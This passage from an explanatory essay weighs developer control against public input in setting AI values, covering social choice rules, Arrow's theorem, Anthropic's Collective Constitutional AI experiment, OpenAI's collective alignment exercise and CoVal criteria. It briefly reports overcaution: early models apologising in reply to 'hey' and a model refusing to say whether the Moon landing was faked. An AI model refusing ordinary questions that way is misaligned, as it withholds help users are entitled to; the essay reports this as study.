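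One argument for this kind of control is consistency. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, favour public input but acknowledge that voting can produce logically inconsistent conclusions. Suppose three people vote on two premises and a conclusion:

| | Dying people should know the truth unless it would harm them | The truth wouldn't harm this father | The user should tell him |
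|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Karl | Yes | No | No |
| Mei | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A developer who writes the rules can look for such contradictions and remove them.

Safety is a stronger argument because some risks aren't visible in a single comparison. An annotator may reasonably prefer a political message tailored to one voter without considering what would happen if someone sent millions of them. A developer can also see how people misuse its product, while annotators usually can't.

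The third argument is accountability. If a company publishes its rules, users can tell whether an answer they dislike was a mistake or intended, and they can criticise a particular sentence. They can't do this with thousands of unpublished labels. OpenAI reports that many changes to the Model Spec came from public feedback, and in March 2026 it released tests that compare its models' behaviour with the document. Coyne adds that extension keeps responsibility with the developer, so people can hold the company to account when a model causes harm.

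However, publishing a rule doesn't give the public any power to change it. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Many other developers are less open. Chalkidis found that company documents often leave it unclear who chose a model's objectives, and rarely explain which objectives take priority when they conflict.

The case for developer control is therefore strongest for hard safety rules, where the developer has information that the public lacks. It is much weaker for the question about the dying father. OpenAI itself says that intelligence alone can't determine which trade-offs to make between values, and the same is true of technical expertise.

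### The case for public authority

Conitzer and colleagues base their case on social choice theory, which studies how groups can turn individual preferences into a collective decision. They argue that a broader and more explicit process would be fairer, less likely to overlook something important, and more widely accepted.

They start with everyone the system will affect. For the question about the father, this includes the father, who isn't the user and is unlikely to be an annotator. Since a project can't ask everyone affected, it could choose a representative panel by lottery, as some citizens' assemblies do. It could also let people elect representatives or delegate their votes. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives could speak for those who can't easily state their preferences, such as small children.

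The project should then choose its voting rule openly. Standard reward modelling already contains one, the Borda count, but most developers never chose it deliberately. Conitzer and colleagues would add a step in which an explicit rule combines people's rankings before they reach the reward model. They illustrate what is at stake with 23 voters and three options. Here, A could be telling the father, B waiting until he asks, and C finding out how much he wants to know:

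| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, uses the head-to-head results. A beats B 12–11, B beats C 13–10, and C beats A 15–8, so the results form a cycle. Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest of these results, A's win over B, so B wins. The same rankings therefore produce a different winner under each rule.

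Better mathematics can't remove this problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet a few modest conditions unless one person always gets their way. The rule has to work for any set of rankings, produce a consistent order, and rank A above B whenever everyone does. Its ranking of A and B must also depend only on how people rank those two. Most voting rules don't meet the last condition.

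A project can still avoid rules that suit its data badly. Language models often produce several nearly identical answers, which social choice theorists call clones. In the earlier Borda example, the winner changed when the answer that put the father off even if he asked was included. That answer was technically a clone of the advice to wait, because everyone ranked the two next to each other. Conitzer and colleagues recommend considering rules under which clones can't change the result in this way.

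### Two attempts to ask the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because participants in earlier trials had submitted off-topic statements. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

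The researchers used the votes to divide participants into two opinion groups of 708 and 386 people. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agreed, about 76% of all participants would agree, but the score would be only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The cutoff was about 0.72, so a statement needed strong support in both groups.

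About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution, or list of principles, also appeared in the one Anthropic had written for its Claude models. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers trained two otherwise identical models, one on each constitution. The models did equally well in language and mathematics tests, and people found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists believe it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

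The organisers still made many of the decisions. They removed some statements, merged others and reworded the rest as instructions. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2023 account of the same project, adds that the first models prioritised harmlessness so heavily that one answered "hey" with an apology for its earlier replies. Staff fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight. The public had not voted on this setting, which mattered far more than staff had expected.

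OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international exercise involving about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. An AI judge then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the judge about 80% of the time, although OpenAI notes that the judge's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the rules. The disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

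According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Participants also wanted erotica for consenting adults and more political content tailored to individuals. OpenAI postponed the erotica, and it rejected the tailored political content because of the risk of targeted persuasion on a large scale.

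In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about community views, and OpenAI kept the authority to decide. The company was open about this, so it avoided misattribution. Its reason for rejecting tailored political content also illustrates the case for developer control. But participants never saw the final proposals, so they couldn't say whether OpenAI had understood their views.

### A minority that always loses

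Coyne notes that people often consider majority rule fair when there are many votes, because those who lose on one question can win on another. This requires the minority to change from question to question. Suppose the public splits 60–40 on each of 300 contested items. If a random 40% loses each time, almost everyone wins on between 155 and 205 items, but if the same 40% loses each time, they win on none. The totals for each item are the same in both cases, so a project can tell whether the same people always lose only if it keeps each annotator's labels.

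Better representation doesn't solve this. On a perfectly representative panel of 100 people, the smaller camp has 40 seats and still loses every vote. Representation helps more when annotators provide evidence, because some may recognise a harm that others would miss.

Giving the minority's votes extra weight doesn't solve the problem either. If each of its 40 votes counts as 1.4, the minority has 56 votes and still loses all 300 times. If each counts as 1.6, it has 64 and wins all 300 times. The project could instead let the minority decide 40% of the items, but the model might then recommend candour to one family and silence to another in the same position.

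A model's reply can often reflect more than one side. Some voting rules select several answers that together represent the voters, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest combining these into one reply. But a combined reply can't settle whether a model should comply with a request or refuse. Developers could also build separate models for different groups, but Conitzer and colleagues warn that this could divide people unnecessarily and create conflicts between the models.

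Requiring support from every group, as Huang and colleagues did, gives a minority something close to a veto. This protects it from principles it strongly opposes, but doesn't help it get the ones it wants. Because the groups disagreed, the public constitution included neither a statement that put the common good above individual rights nor one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers acknowledge leaving trade-offs between principles to the model. A vote on candour with the dying might also end in disagreement, and the model's answer would then depend on its earlier training.

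Protected limits would guard against the worst losses. A project could decide, for instance, that no majority can make the model ridicule a family's religious customs around death. Overridable defaults would also help, because a user who disagrees with one could get different advice by adding a sentence such as "In our family, we wait for the dying person to raise it." A minority that loses a vote about a hard rule has no such remedy, which is a good reason to keep contested values out of the hard rules wherever safety allows.

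People may also accept being outvoted if they trust the process. *What are human values* (2024) reports a trial in which 500 Americans considered which values should guide a model's answers to three divisive prompts, including one about abortion. About 89% thought the outcome was fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest. But the trial used only three prompts, so participants had little opportunity to be outvoted repeatedly.

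### Principles in place of annotators

Constitutional AI, the method behind the Anthropic experiment, replaces many human labels with an AI judge's. The judge reads a written principle and two answers, and its probability of choosing each answer becomes the training label. Influence over the labels therefore shifts from annotators to the people who write the principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such principles more easily than crowdworkers' "opaque choices", but warns that the collective version still involves a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues' experiment relied less on majority rule than a simple vote would, because it required support in both groups.

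The people who write a constitution influence the labels through how many principles favour each value, as well as through what the principles say. If six principles favour comforting answers and two favour candid ones, and the judge applies one of the eight at random to each comparison, the comforting answer would win about 75% of the labels. Anthropic's own constitution used the word "harmless" six times. For the public version, the researchers merged similar statements so that repetition wouldn't give an idea extra weight, although Anthropic acknowledged that keeping the duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better.

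The judge's interpretation matters too. The principle "Choose the kinder response" doesn't specify whether it is kinder to tell the father or to wait, so the judge has to rely on what it learned in training. OpenAI warns that the ranking depends partly on which model does the judging. It is also uncertain how closely the finished model will follow a given principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for Constitutional AI.

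*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers turned public opinion into more specific criteria. Participants in the 2025 exercise wrote and rated criteria for good answers, about 15 for each of 986 prompts. The researchers published the full set, including contradictions, and a core set with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. They warn that the core set often reflects the participants' dominant views.

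One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The core criteria require the model to avoid personal opinions, but also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. These two criteria are hard to reconcile, and although many people would endorse the second, a parent with traditional religious beliefs would not.

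The core set matched the crowd's combined ranking of new answers on 76% of comparisons, and the full set on 75%. The researchers had averaged everyone's rankings before making the comparison, so this doesn't show that the core set preserved minority views.

Written criteria make such choices easier to challenge. Hitzig and colleagues point out that a critic can remove a disputed criterion and check whether the models' scores change. Choosing the criteria fairly is harder. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to generate constitutions from people's reasons and values, but describes doing this fairly, with input from a wide range of people, as an unsolved problem.
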